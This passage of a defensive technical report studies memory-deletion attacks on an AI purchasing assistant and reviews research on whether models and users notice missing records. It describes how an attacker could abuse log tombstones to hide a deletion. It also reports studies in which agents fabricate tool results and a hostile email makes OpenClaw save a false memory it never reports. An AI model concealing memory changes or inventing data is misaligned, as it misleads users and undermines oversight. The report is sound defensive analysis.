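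| Retrieve | Search text, identifiers returned and their ranks | Nobody can tell whether the agent received the rule |

Entries for writes matter most, because an inspector needs them to compare the log with the store. In the Halden example, that comparison would expose the deletion even though the recorder never received the deletion event, unless the entry for writing record 4 were also missing.

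An entry also needs enough detail. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether an action is logged from whether its entry has enough information to reconstruct the action. Sharif's format stores a hash of a tool's parameters instead of the parameters. This protects privacy, but an investigator might see that the assistant deleted something without seeing what it deleted. The investigator could test a guess only by reproducing the original parameters exactly.

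Sharif's rules also let an operator erase a log entry by replacing it with a tombstone that keeps the original hash. Verifiers then accept the broken link, even though the rules don't require a new signature on the tombstone. An attacker who could write to the log could therefore blank out the entry that records the deletion of record 4 and cite a privacy request as the reason. The session's summary hash would still match, because it depends on the hashes that the tombstone preserves. As with MemLineage, each tombstone should require the owner's signature.

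Retrievals need their own log entries because an agent can fail to retrieve a rule even when the memory store is intact. Agent Flight Recorder's context provenance would show that record 4 was not among the memories retrieved for the Halden payment. The payment software could make the same check before paying Halden and refuse unless the assistant had retrieved record 4. The software would have to keep its own list of required records where the assistant can't change it.

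## Whether models notice missing text: AbsenceBench

The logs and recorders described so far would matter less if an assistant could detect on its own that record 4 was gone. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested an easier version of that problem by giving 14 language models an original text and a shortened copy, and asking each model to list exactly what the copy lacked.

### The test and the scores

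The benchmark has 4,302 items of three kinds: poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and code changes from popular GitHub projects. Fu and colleagues removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers. The original and edited versions together averaged about 5,000 tokens, far less than any of the models could read.

They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of listed lines that were really missing) with recall (the share of missing lines that the model listed):

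F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose ten lines are missing and a model lists eight lines, six of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.67. Recall alone would be easy to game, because a model could get perfect recall by copying out the whole poem. With a 100-line poem, that answer would have a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of only about 0.18.

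| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

These scores (in percent) are low for a task that a simple program could solve perfectly. Mixtral gets a perfect score at finding one odd sentence in a text of the same length. "Thinking" means the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. This raised the scores of Gemini and Claude by a relative 7.9% on average, but used about 8,000 extra tokens per item, more than the two copies contain together.

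The models were much better at finding additions than deletions. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter books, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. The choice of insert may explain part of the difference, since a sentence from a children's novel looks out of place in a poem and even more so in code. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage by inserting invented lines that resembled the surrounding text, and three newer models still scored close to the maximum on code.

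When Fu and colleagues deleted between none and half of each text, the models did worse on poems and numbers with fewer deletions. Fu and colleagues suggest that heavy deletion removes neighbouring lines together, so a model can recite a run of missing text without interruption. The scoring probably contributes too, because a given number of false alarms lowers precision more when few lines are missing. This trend is unfavourable for a memory store, because an attacker who deletes one record out of 1,000 removes only 0.1% of the store, a hundredth of the benchmark's usual rate.

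### Is attention to blame?

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the attention mechanism. For each token, the model computes a query, compares it with the keys of other tokens, and draws most heavily on the tokens whose keys match best. The model can attend to an inserted line because its tokens have keys, but a deleted line leaves no keys in the shortened copy for a query to match.

To test this, AbsenceBench put a marker in the shortened copy wherever a line was missing. The marker was either a row of ten underscores or the words "missing line" in angle brackets.

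| Model | No marker | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |

The worded marker raised scores by an average of 41.9% in relative terms, or 16 to 22 percentage points. That fits the hypothesis but doesn't confirm it, because a marker also tells the model how many gaps there are and where. The model then only has to find the neighbouring lines in the original and copy the text between them. Markers would help a person in the same way. Fu and colleagues also did not measure attention inside any model, and the original copy does contain keys for the deleted line. Much of the difficulty remained even with every gap marked, as Claude's score on code rose from 35.7% to only 64.9%.

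### Results since 2025

In mid-2026 the four highest scores on the AbsenceBench website still belonged to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Tong and colleagues, including three members of the original AbsenceBench team, ran a similar test on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They used contracts, code changes and maths problems, again with a tenth of the lines missing, and found detection still far from perfect. GPT-5.2 did best in most settings. Thinking consistently helped GPT-5.2 on contracts but mostly didn't help Gemini. Stray spaces inside words, which are common in scanned documents, generally lowered scores.

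No one appears to have published AbsenceBench scores for the leading models of late 2026, which may well do much better than the models already tested. An agent that can run code doesn't need to notice missing text itself, because it can call a program that compares two files.

Such a program can't help when two texts state the same facts in different words. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this problem in medicine, where software drafts a clinical note from a recorded consultation and a second model, the judge, checks the note. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with one complete version and one with a single error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the rest. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight judge designs, the figure was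 79% to 94% for added or altered facts and 50% to 63% for omissions.

New wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt tuning did not make the judges usable. It helped to have a model list every fact in the transcript and check each one against the note. One version of this method found 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. A more elaborate version found 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. Both failed when the note repeated the missing fact under another heading. The eight judges could not reason before answering, so a model that can might do better.

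The engineering firm could use the same method if it had the owner's old conversations but no log. A model could list every standing rule in them and look for each one in the memory store. Judging by Fox and colleagues' results, the model would overlook many missing rules, but it would at least have specific rules to look for.

### What the victim of an omission attack lacks

AbsenceBench gives the model both the original text and the version with parts missing, but after an omission attack the purchasing assistant has only five records and no original to compare them with. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that supplying both versions may overstate how well models would do in realistic situations.

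Without an original to compare against, the assistant can only look for signs that a careless attacker left, such as a skipped record number or a note that refers to the missing rule.

If the attacker has removed those signs too, no reader can detect the loss from the text alone. The five records are identical to those of a firm whose owner never dictated the rule, so a model has no basis for behaving differently at the two firms. It might still refuse to pay because the invoice gives a new bank account number, a common sign of fraud, but it would refuse just as often at the firm that never had the rule. This caution is valuable, but it doesn't show that the model noticed a missing record.

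### Noticing signs inside the text

No one appears to have published a test of whether models notice a skipped number or a dangling reference in an agent's memory. Related experiments suggest models often overlook gaps that don't stop them from working.

In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), language models of every size tested often approved worked solutions that had a step deleted. In another test, the models were up to 42 percentage points less likely to flag a missing fact when the text asserted it than when a question asked for it. The researchers conclude that models check for a problem when it leaves them nothing to proceed on. Record 4 is a prohibition, so its absence removes an obstacle to the payment.

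*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested whether models could review a list of acceptable answers without seeing the correct list. In one version, an algorithm defined the correct answers, so a reviewer could in principle work out what was missing. A frontier model reported missing items in 63.6% of the incomplete lists, but also in 54.4% of the complete ones. This difference of 9 percentage points was too small to rule out chance. For wrongly added items, the difference was 30 points. Smaller models rarely found the missing items. The frontier model suggested additions more often but was no better at finding the right ones.

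Models show the same weakness with images. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models on 452 images, each edited to remove an essential part of an object, and asked whether the part was visible. The models correctly reported its absence in 39.6% to 70.1% of cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol 46.9%, while human annotators scored 97.6%. On the unedited images, every model was right at least 94% of the time. People could spot the missing part without seeing the original because they knew what the object should look like. Nobody can know in the same way which rules a small firm should have, since many firms have no rule about Halden Tools.

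### Detecting an altered conversation

An attacker might also tamper with a conversation's history. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell that someone else had written part of their output. (This is not the group that recreated the OpenClaw inbox.) Wang's team picked questions about preferences that a model always answered the same way, such as whether it preferred independent or blockbuster video games. They then inserted text into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether it had written all of its messages.

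When the inserted text contradicted its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected the tampering in 9% to 35% of cases. It never flagged a genuine conversation. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on altered and genuine conversations, was therefore 55% to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the strongest prompt tested, it detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning.

The models sometimes relied on superficial clues. In transcripts of coding work, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence, and removing them changed the results substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite error and denied having done most of its own successful work.

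All of these experiments inserted or replaced text. Foreign text can have the wrong style or express the wrong opinion, but a deletion leaves only sentences that belong in the conversation. A model that recognizes every forged message could still miss the deletion of the turn in which the owner dictated record 4.

### Questions about missing memories

Memory benchmarks are somewhat closer to the purchasing assistant's situation, because some of their questions have no answer in the stored records. LongMemEval, a widely used benchmark, tests whether a system can recall facts from long chat histories. A version described in *Drawing on Memory* (2026) has 80 ordinary questions and 20 that the agent should decline to answer because they are about things the user never mentioned. Under the grading instructions reproduced in *HEAMS* (2026), a comparison of memory systems, a model gets credit if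 it identifies the question as unanswerable, for example by saying that the information is incomplete.

According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), only a few benchmarks reward this behaviour. A good overall score doesn't guarantee it. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), the most accurate memory system made the fewest false statements. But 93.9% of its errors were specific wrong answers rather than admissions that it didn't know, compared with 62.7% for the least accurate system.

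Other researchers deleted the text containing the answers, which resembles an omission attack more closely, and their results vary widely. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that searches scientific papers. Its developers asked 50 questions that each depended on a single paper, then removed those papers and asked again. The assistant now declined to answer 80% to 89% of the questions it had first answered correctly, depending on the model it used.

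Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, got much worse results with general-knowledge questions. They deleted the relevant Wikipedia articles from an index of 21 million passages, but the search tool still returned its five best matches, as most search tools do. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 16% of the questions in one set and 41% in the other. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined at most 2%. Those two models often answered from what they had learned in training, sometimes correctly, but Opus 5.5 was wrong or hedged about half the time.

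Models have less knowledge to draw on when questions are about obscure papers, which may explain part of the difference between these two studies. Results also vary by product. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested three commercial document-search systems on questions they should have declined, with 54 trials each. CustomGPT.ai answered in 9 trials, OpenAI's system in 12 and Google's Gemini in 53.

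Newer models are not reliably better. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 27 models on questions about wiki pages created after the search collection's cut-off date. Newer and larger models did not consistently report that they lacked the answer. Search results helped models recognize the gap, but ten passages helped less than five. Without search, thinking made 8 of 13 models significantly less likely to report that they lacked the answer and made none more likely.

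Even the good results are only limited reassurance for the engineering firm, because the models in these tests were always asked for the missing information, and the forged invoice contains no such request.

A missing record may also leave the model's answer unchanged. In development tests for *SELD* (2026), researchers deleted a key sentence from a text and, separately, an unimportant one of similar length. In 63% to 78% of cases, neither deletion changed the answer. A firm that checks only whether its assistant still gives the expected answers could therefore miss a deletion.

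### When a tool returns nothing useful

An agent reads its memory through a tool, so how it reacts to failed tool calls is relevant too. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made sure the tool never returned one. They counted a response as dishonest if the model stated a value anyway or gave a false reason for declining, such as an invented company policy.

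The benchmark has 1,024 items, and the main analysis covers the 688 that are requests for something the tool was supposed to provide. The table shows the results with a typical business prompt.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| An error or timeout message | 0.0% |
| "OK", but with the response cut off | 3.5% |
| "OK", but with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", but without the requested field | 14.0% |
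| "OK", but with outdated or unavailable information | 18.6% |
| "OK", but with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "OK", but with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |

The model was honest whenever the tool reported a failure. The worst result came from a placeholder, although placeholders helped in AbsenceBench. AbsenceBench asked models to look for gaps, while the model in this experiment received "[REDACTED]" in place of the expected value, under a status of "OK". A marker therefore has to make clear that something has gone wrong.

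Sethi and colleagues added a short instruction to the prompt that required the model to write a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering. Dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87% across all kinds of failure. The instruction also worked with the standard prompts of three agent frameworks, although 3.6% to 6.1% of responses there were still dishonest. The full experiment covered only one fairly old model, but three others showed the same pattern in a smaller set of tests.

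Partial results are especially risky. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents on real faults such as locked databases and denied permissions. Agents confidently fabricated results in 6% to 26% of the runs with a fault, and in as many as 38% when a tool returned only part of the data. When a tool refused outright, they tended to report the failure honestly. If a memory store holds only five of its six records, reading it still appears to succeed, so the assistant gets even less warning than it would from a truncated response.

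### How to word a marker, and where to put it

Chandradevan and colleagues also tested what agents do when a search tool reports that it found nothing. They replaced the irrelevant passages with a notice that the index might not contain the information. A longer version also suggested trying a different query or answering "unknown". For comparison, they left the search results unchanged and added an instruction to the system message to answer "unknown" if there was no supporting evidence. Each cell below gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that the agent declined to answer, first on 257 questions from Natural Questions and then on 300 from HotpotQA.

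| Agent | Ordinary results | Instruction in system message | Notice from the tool | Notice with suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15 / 12 | 20 / 18 | 91 / 97 | 95 / 99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 / 41 | 25 / 47 | 34 / 80 | 70 / 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 / 2 | 11 / 17 | 2 / 4 | 6 / 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 / 2 | 21 / 20 | 3 / 5 | 5 / 7 |

The notice worked very well on Qwen and fairly well on Haiku, especially when it included instructions for what to do next. A mild warning above the usual passages made almost no difference to Haiku. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 largely ignored the notice and responded better to the system message, but in at most about a fifth of cases. Ignoring the notice was not always a mistake, because the two models answered 39% of these questions correctly from memory. They couldn't recall a private rule such as record 4 that way, so these figures may not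 apply to an assistant's memory.

All of these notices came from an experimenter who knew which questions had lost their answers. Software that had to identify those questions from the search results did much worse. A simple predictor based on search scores identified 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. A language model judge identified 61% and 71%, but it also rejected the results for 28% and 36% of the answerable questions.

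This guesswork is avoidable in a memory store, because a program can compare the store with a log of its records. The comparison needs no judgement about meaning and will find even one missing number among thousands. Fox and colleagues point out that markers were no use to their medical judges because nobody knew where the gaps were, but in a memory store the log shows where they are.

The program should then tell the assistant what it found. If it silently loaded five records, the assistant still wouldn't know that one was missing, and a bare "[missing]" in place of record 4 might not be enough. A better notice would be "Record 4, a standing rule from the owner, is missing. Make no payments until the owner has restored it." Naming the failure and giving an instruction, as this notice does, both helped in the experiments.

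The notice should go in the system message, because text there had the most effect on Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and compaction did not remove rules from it in the ConstraintRot tests. Only the comparison program should be able to write the notice, because an attacker who could forge one could stop the firm's payments. Since some models may ignore even a clear notice, the payment software should also refuse to pay until the missing record is restored.

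After a search, the program should check only for the records the firm has listed as required for the payment, because a notice for every record outside the results would make the important notices easy to miss. If a required rule is missing from the results, the program could load it directly from the store, so the assistant wouldn't have to notice that it was missing.

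## Whether users notice: the missing ChatGPT memories of November 2025

In early November 2025, some ChatGPT users found that all their saved memories had disappeared. TechRadar's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* quoted one user whose whole "saved memory" panel went blank just after ChatGPT saved a recipe. Others on Reddit reported the same problem, including a business customer who saw it on desktop, mobile and web. TechRadar found no acknowledgement of the problem on OpenAI's status page and told readers their memories were "almost certainly safe".

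*Outage in OpenAI* (2025), a copy of OpenAI's status notices published by the monitoring service IsDown, dates the first notice to 6 November at 6:38 p.m., apparently UTC. OpenAI wrote that it was investigating missing memories, and posted a similar notice at 9:11 p.m. In later updates on its status page, OpenAI reported a partial recovery for some affected users and warned that people who had created memories during the incident might still see gaps. It then announced that it had identified the root cause and was rolling out a fix, and finally that all affected services had fully recovered, though the date of the full recovery is unclear.

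OpenAI did not publish the number of users affected or explain the root cause, and its notices don't mention an attack. It is also unclear whether users or OpenAI noticed first. TechRadar's article suggests that users complained before OpenAI acknowledged the problem, but OpenAI's staff may already have known about it.

OpenAI didn't say in its final notice whether it had filled the gaps it had warned about. Those gaps resemble an omission attack more closely than the blank panels do. Suppose the owner of the engineering firm had dictated record 4, the phone check for Halden Tools, during the incident, and the other five records earlier. After a partial recovery, the panel would show those five, and the owner, relieved to see them again, might not think to check for record 4.

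### What complaints can't show

Only people who notice a loss complain about it, so we can't tell from complaints how many losses go unnoticed. Suppose half of the people who notice a loss complain, and 50 people complain. Then 100 people noticed a loss, but there could have been 100 losses, all noticed, or 10,000 losses, of which users noticed 1%.

Anyone who opens a blank memory panel is likely to notice, but someone who never opens it might only find ChatGPT's answers a little less personal. A blank panel can also have a harmless explanation. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users* advised readers to check whether they had switched memory off or were working in a project with its own separate memory. Logging out and back in had also brought memories back for some people.

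ChatGPT may not explain a loss correctly. In the OpenAI forum thread *ChatGPT Suddenly Forgot Everything*, a subscriber reported in March 2025 that two years of memories had disappeared. ChatGPT told the user that persistent memory was not enabled, although the settings showed that it was.

The November incident therefore provides no estimate of how often users catch a single missing record. No one appears to have measured this.

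### Do users know what should be there?

To notice that a memory is missing, a user has to know that it existed, and ChatGPT creates most memories without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) searched participants' conversations for explicit requests to remember something and found none behind 96% of memory entries. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar figure, 95.36% of 7,051 memory updates. A search for explicit wording can miss indirect requests, so the true share of unrequested memories may be lower. Still, most users probably couldn't list what their panel ought to contain. The owner has a better chance of noticing that record 4 is missing because they dictated it, but a colleague who took over the assistant would not have that advantage.

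For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT's memory. One had turned the feature on but never opened the panel for managing it. Another was unsure whether a memory feature existed. Two believed memory lasted only within a single conversation. A user with that belief would expect ChatGPT to forget everything by the next chat, so a lost memory would seem normal.

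One participant asked to be told which memory an update had replaced, and another wanted a warning icon and the chance to accept or reject the update. Zhang, Ma and colleagues caution that extra control takes mental effort and can tire people. Their interviews show several misconceptions but not how common they are, and the researchers did not test whether anyone could spot a missing memory.

*What should AI forget?* (2026) points out that memory panels rely on users to notice unwanted entries and remove them one at a time. A missing entry is harder to deal with because the panel doesn't show it.

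Users can also ask the assistant what it remembers. *HEAMS* tests such answers by having a language model judge whether the assistant reports the relevant memories completely, with their origins and dates, and without inventing any. The judge has a list of points that each answer should cover, so an assistant that had lost a relevant memory would score lower. An owner has no such list, so if the assistant had lost record 4 and described the other five accurately, its answer could seem complete. OpenAI says ChatGPT can also list some of the sources behind a reply, but a deleted memory can't appear in that list.

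ChatGPT's newer memory summary makes checking even harder, because ChatGPT keeps rewriting it. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a note says that the user is going to Singapore in July, and after the trip ChatGPT changes it to say that the user went. These rewrites keep the memory current, but they also mean that a user can't treat a change as a warning sign.

The user Deltarune complains in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, that the summary makes it harder to manage individual memories. Another user in the thread asks for a version history, a way to export memories, and pinned memories that ChatGPT can't rewrite or merge. Users can switch back to the old list where OpenAI offers the option.

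### What OpenClaw tells its user

The agent's own reply gives the user another chance to notice a change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that conducted the interviews, tested this on OpenClaw and similar agents in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. Among harmless emails, they placed a hostile one designed to make the agent save a false memory without telling the user. They tested only adding memories, not deleting them.

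OpenClaw's chat shows the agent's replies, questions and status reports. By default, it hides the model's reasoning, tool calls and tool results, so users see a memory change only if the agent mentions it or they open the memory files. Users can turn on a setting that shows tool activity.

OpenClaw hides more when it runs on a schedule with no user present. If the agent's reply starts or ends with a set phrase meaning that nothing needs attention, the software removes the phrase and discards the rest if it is 300 characters or shorter. If the agent mentioned a deleted memory in a short note next to the phrase, the owner would never see it.

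When a user asked OpenClaw, running GPT-5.4, to check email, it saved the false memory in 94.6% of the 56 test cases. In 82.1% of cases, its reply contained no hint of the attack, and in scheduled runs, none of the replies did. The researchers then added a sentence to the user's request: "In your reply, tell me what you checked and what actions you took."

| Agent | No hint in reply, ordinary request | No hint, with added sentence | Full success, ordinary request | Full success, with added sentence |
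|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 82.1% | 7.1% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| Hermes, GPT-5.4 | 58.9% | 5.4% | 51.8% | 3.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 25.0% | 71.4% | 19.6% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% | 23.2% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

Full success means the agent saved the false memory, gave no hint of it, and later acted on it. The added sentence helped most with GPT-5.4. Including it takes the user almost no effort, although someone still has to read the longer reply. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, revealed the false memory in most cases even without the sentence, because it wrote its reasoning into its replies. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that this implies better-behaved agents, which keep their replies short, make an attack harder to notice.

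No people took part in these tests. A language model judged whether each reply revealed the attack. Real users would probably notice less than the table suggests, because a busy user could easily skip a sentence that the judge counted as a disclosure. The researchers assumed that users don't routinely inspect memory files, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

The results apply only partly to deletion. If a prompt injection made the agent delete record 4, the deletion would be one of the hidden tool calls, and asking for a list of actions might expose it. But the agent might treat deleting an "outdated" note as routine tidying and leave it off the list. If an insider deleted the record directly, the agent would not produce a reply. The added sentence also wouldn't help with invoices the assistant processes overnight, unless the software saved the list for the owner to read in the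 morning.

### Experiments on missing information

In psychology, omission neglect is the tendency to judge incomplete information as if it were complete. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022) reports four experiments on it with 476 participants. In the first, 39 students read an advertisement for a fictitious pen that listed four features, such as writing smoothly, but left out four other important ones, such as ink that doesn't smear. Before reading it, the students did a word-association task with either neutral words or pleasant ones meant to put them in a good mood.

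The students then rated the pen on scales from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Neutral mood | Good mood |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of buying the pen | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Four features left out of the advertisement | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Four features in the advertisement | 5.8 | 5.6 |

Students in a neutral mood rated the unmentioned features quite favourably, although they had no information about them. Those in a good mood were more cautious. The two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations on buying the pen and about 0.7 on the unmentioned features, which are large and medium effects by the usual standards. The small difference for the listed features could easily be due to chance.

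Mantel and colleagues interpret the lower ratings as evidence that the students noticed the omissions. This evidence is indirect, because a rating doesn't show whether a particular student noticed anything, and the sample of 39 students is small. The experiment was also about a purchase rather than rules the participants had written. Still, it suggests that someone who reads the five remaining records, which look sensible, might assume the firm's other arrangements are sensible too.

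The earlier research that Mantel and colleagues review is more useful to the firm than the effect of mood. People who know a product well are more likely to notice what a description leaves out, because they know what they need to find. Telling people that information may be missing also helps. The owner, who knows about the earlier fraud, is therefore a better reviewer than a new bookkeeper, but the bookkeeper could do well with a list of what to look for.

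In a related finding, called the feature-positive effect, animals and people learn more easily from the presence of something than from its absence. *Production and perception rules underlying visual patterns* includes a small demonstration with eight pigeons. Four learned to peck at images with a flaw in the colour pattern, and four to peck at images without one. The first group learned significantly faster (*p* = 0.029). With groups of four, this *p*-value corresponds to the most extreme possible result, in which every bird in the first group learned faster than every bird in the second.

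*Mechanisms of object recognition* attributes the effect to learning from errors. When the rewarded pictures share a feature, each success strengthens the bird's response to that feature. When the unrewarded pictures share it instead, the bird must first learn to respond to each of the varied backgrounds separately, which takes longer. This explanation has limited relevance to the firm, because the pigeons had many trials and got food when they were right, while an owner who overlooks a missing record gets no feedback until the money is gone.

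Experiments on pictures that change are closer to the task of comparing two versions of a memory panel, but their results conflict. *Detection and identification of change in naturalistic scenes*, by Mondy and Coltheart, cites studies of line drawings in which people identified deleted parts of objects more often than added ones. Other studies found the opposite for whole objects, so the results do not support a general claim that people are worse at spotting deletions. Participants also see both versions, whereas the owner normally sees only the current panel.

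### What would help the owner notice

Change notices work best when there are few of them. Suppose the assistant changes its memory 40 times a week, while standing rules change once a month. A notice for every change would mean about 2,000 a year, and the owner would soon stop reading them. Notices only for changes to standing rules would mean 12 a year, which is reasonable for a rule that protects thousands of euros. Rehberger's demonstration showed that ChatGPT's "Memory updated" notice didn't distinguish additions from deletions, so a better notice would name the record and show the removed text. The memory store's software should send these notices to the owner's phone, because the owner may not look at the assistant's chat for days.

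A dated list of deletions takes less attention because the owner can read it at a convenient time. Under record 6, the assistant already sends a list of payments every Friday. The store's software could send a list of the week's deletions at the same time, with the full text of each record. If nothing was deleted that week, it should still send a message reading "No deletions", because an owner may not notice that a list is missing. The drawback is the delay, since a fraudster who has record 4 deleted on Monday has until Friday to get an invoice paid.

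A user can compare the number of records with last week's in a few seconds, but a single new note would hide the loss of record 4. The software should report additions and deletions separately, or count only standing rules, which rarely change. Neither count would catch an edit that kept record 4 but removed the words "using the number in the contract". Counting also doesn't work for a summary that is continuously rewritten, because it has no fixed number of items.

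The owner can compare the panel with exported copies and recover the wording of a lost rule from them. TechRadar estimates that copying ChatGPT's memories into a document takes less than five minutes, but few people would keep doing it every week, so the software should export the records automatically. It should keep dated copies, because overwriting last week's file after an attack would destroy the evidence. A program can then compare the copies and alert the owner only when a standing rule has changed.

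Restoring memories from a copy took some work during the November incident because ChatGPT had no bulk import, and users had to dictate each lost memory again. Dictating one critical rule takes a minute, but some users had far more to restore. One user in the March 2025 forum thread copied out 100 memories and deleted the originals after ChatGPT replied that it could restore them. It then reported a problem and didn't restore them.

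Periodic review is the most demanding option if it means reading everything. Six records take a minute, but several hundred could take an hour, and research on omission neglect suggests that a reader would judge the list by what it contains and overlook what is missing. A short checklist kept outside the assistant makes the job easier because the reviewer can look for specific records, such as the Halden phone check. With a monthly review, a rule deleted at a random time would stay missing for about two weeks on average, so the owner should also go through the checklist before approving any new bank account.

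If the owner can spare only a minute a week, the best use of it is probably reading a short report sent with the Friday payments list. A program would compare the standing rules with last week's copy and include the full text of anything that had changed. In most weeks, the report would be one line long.
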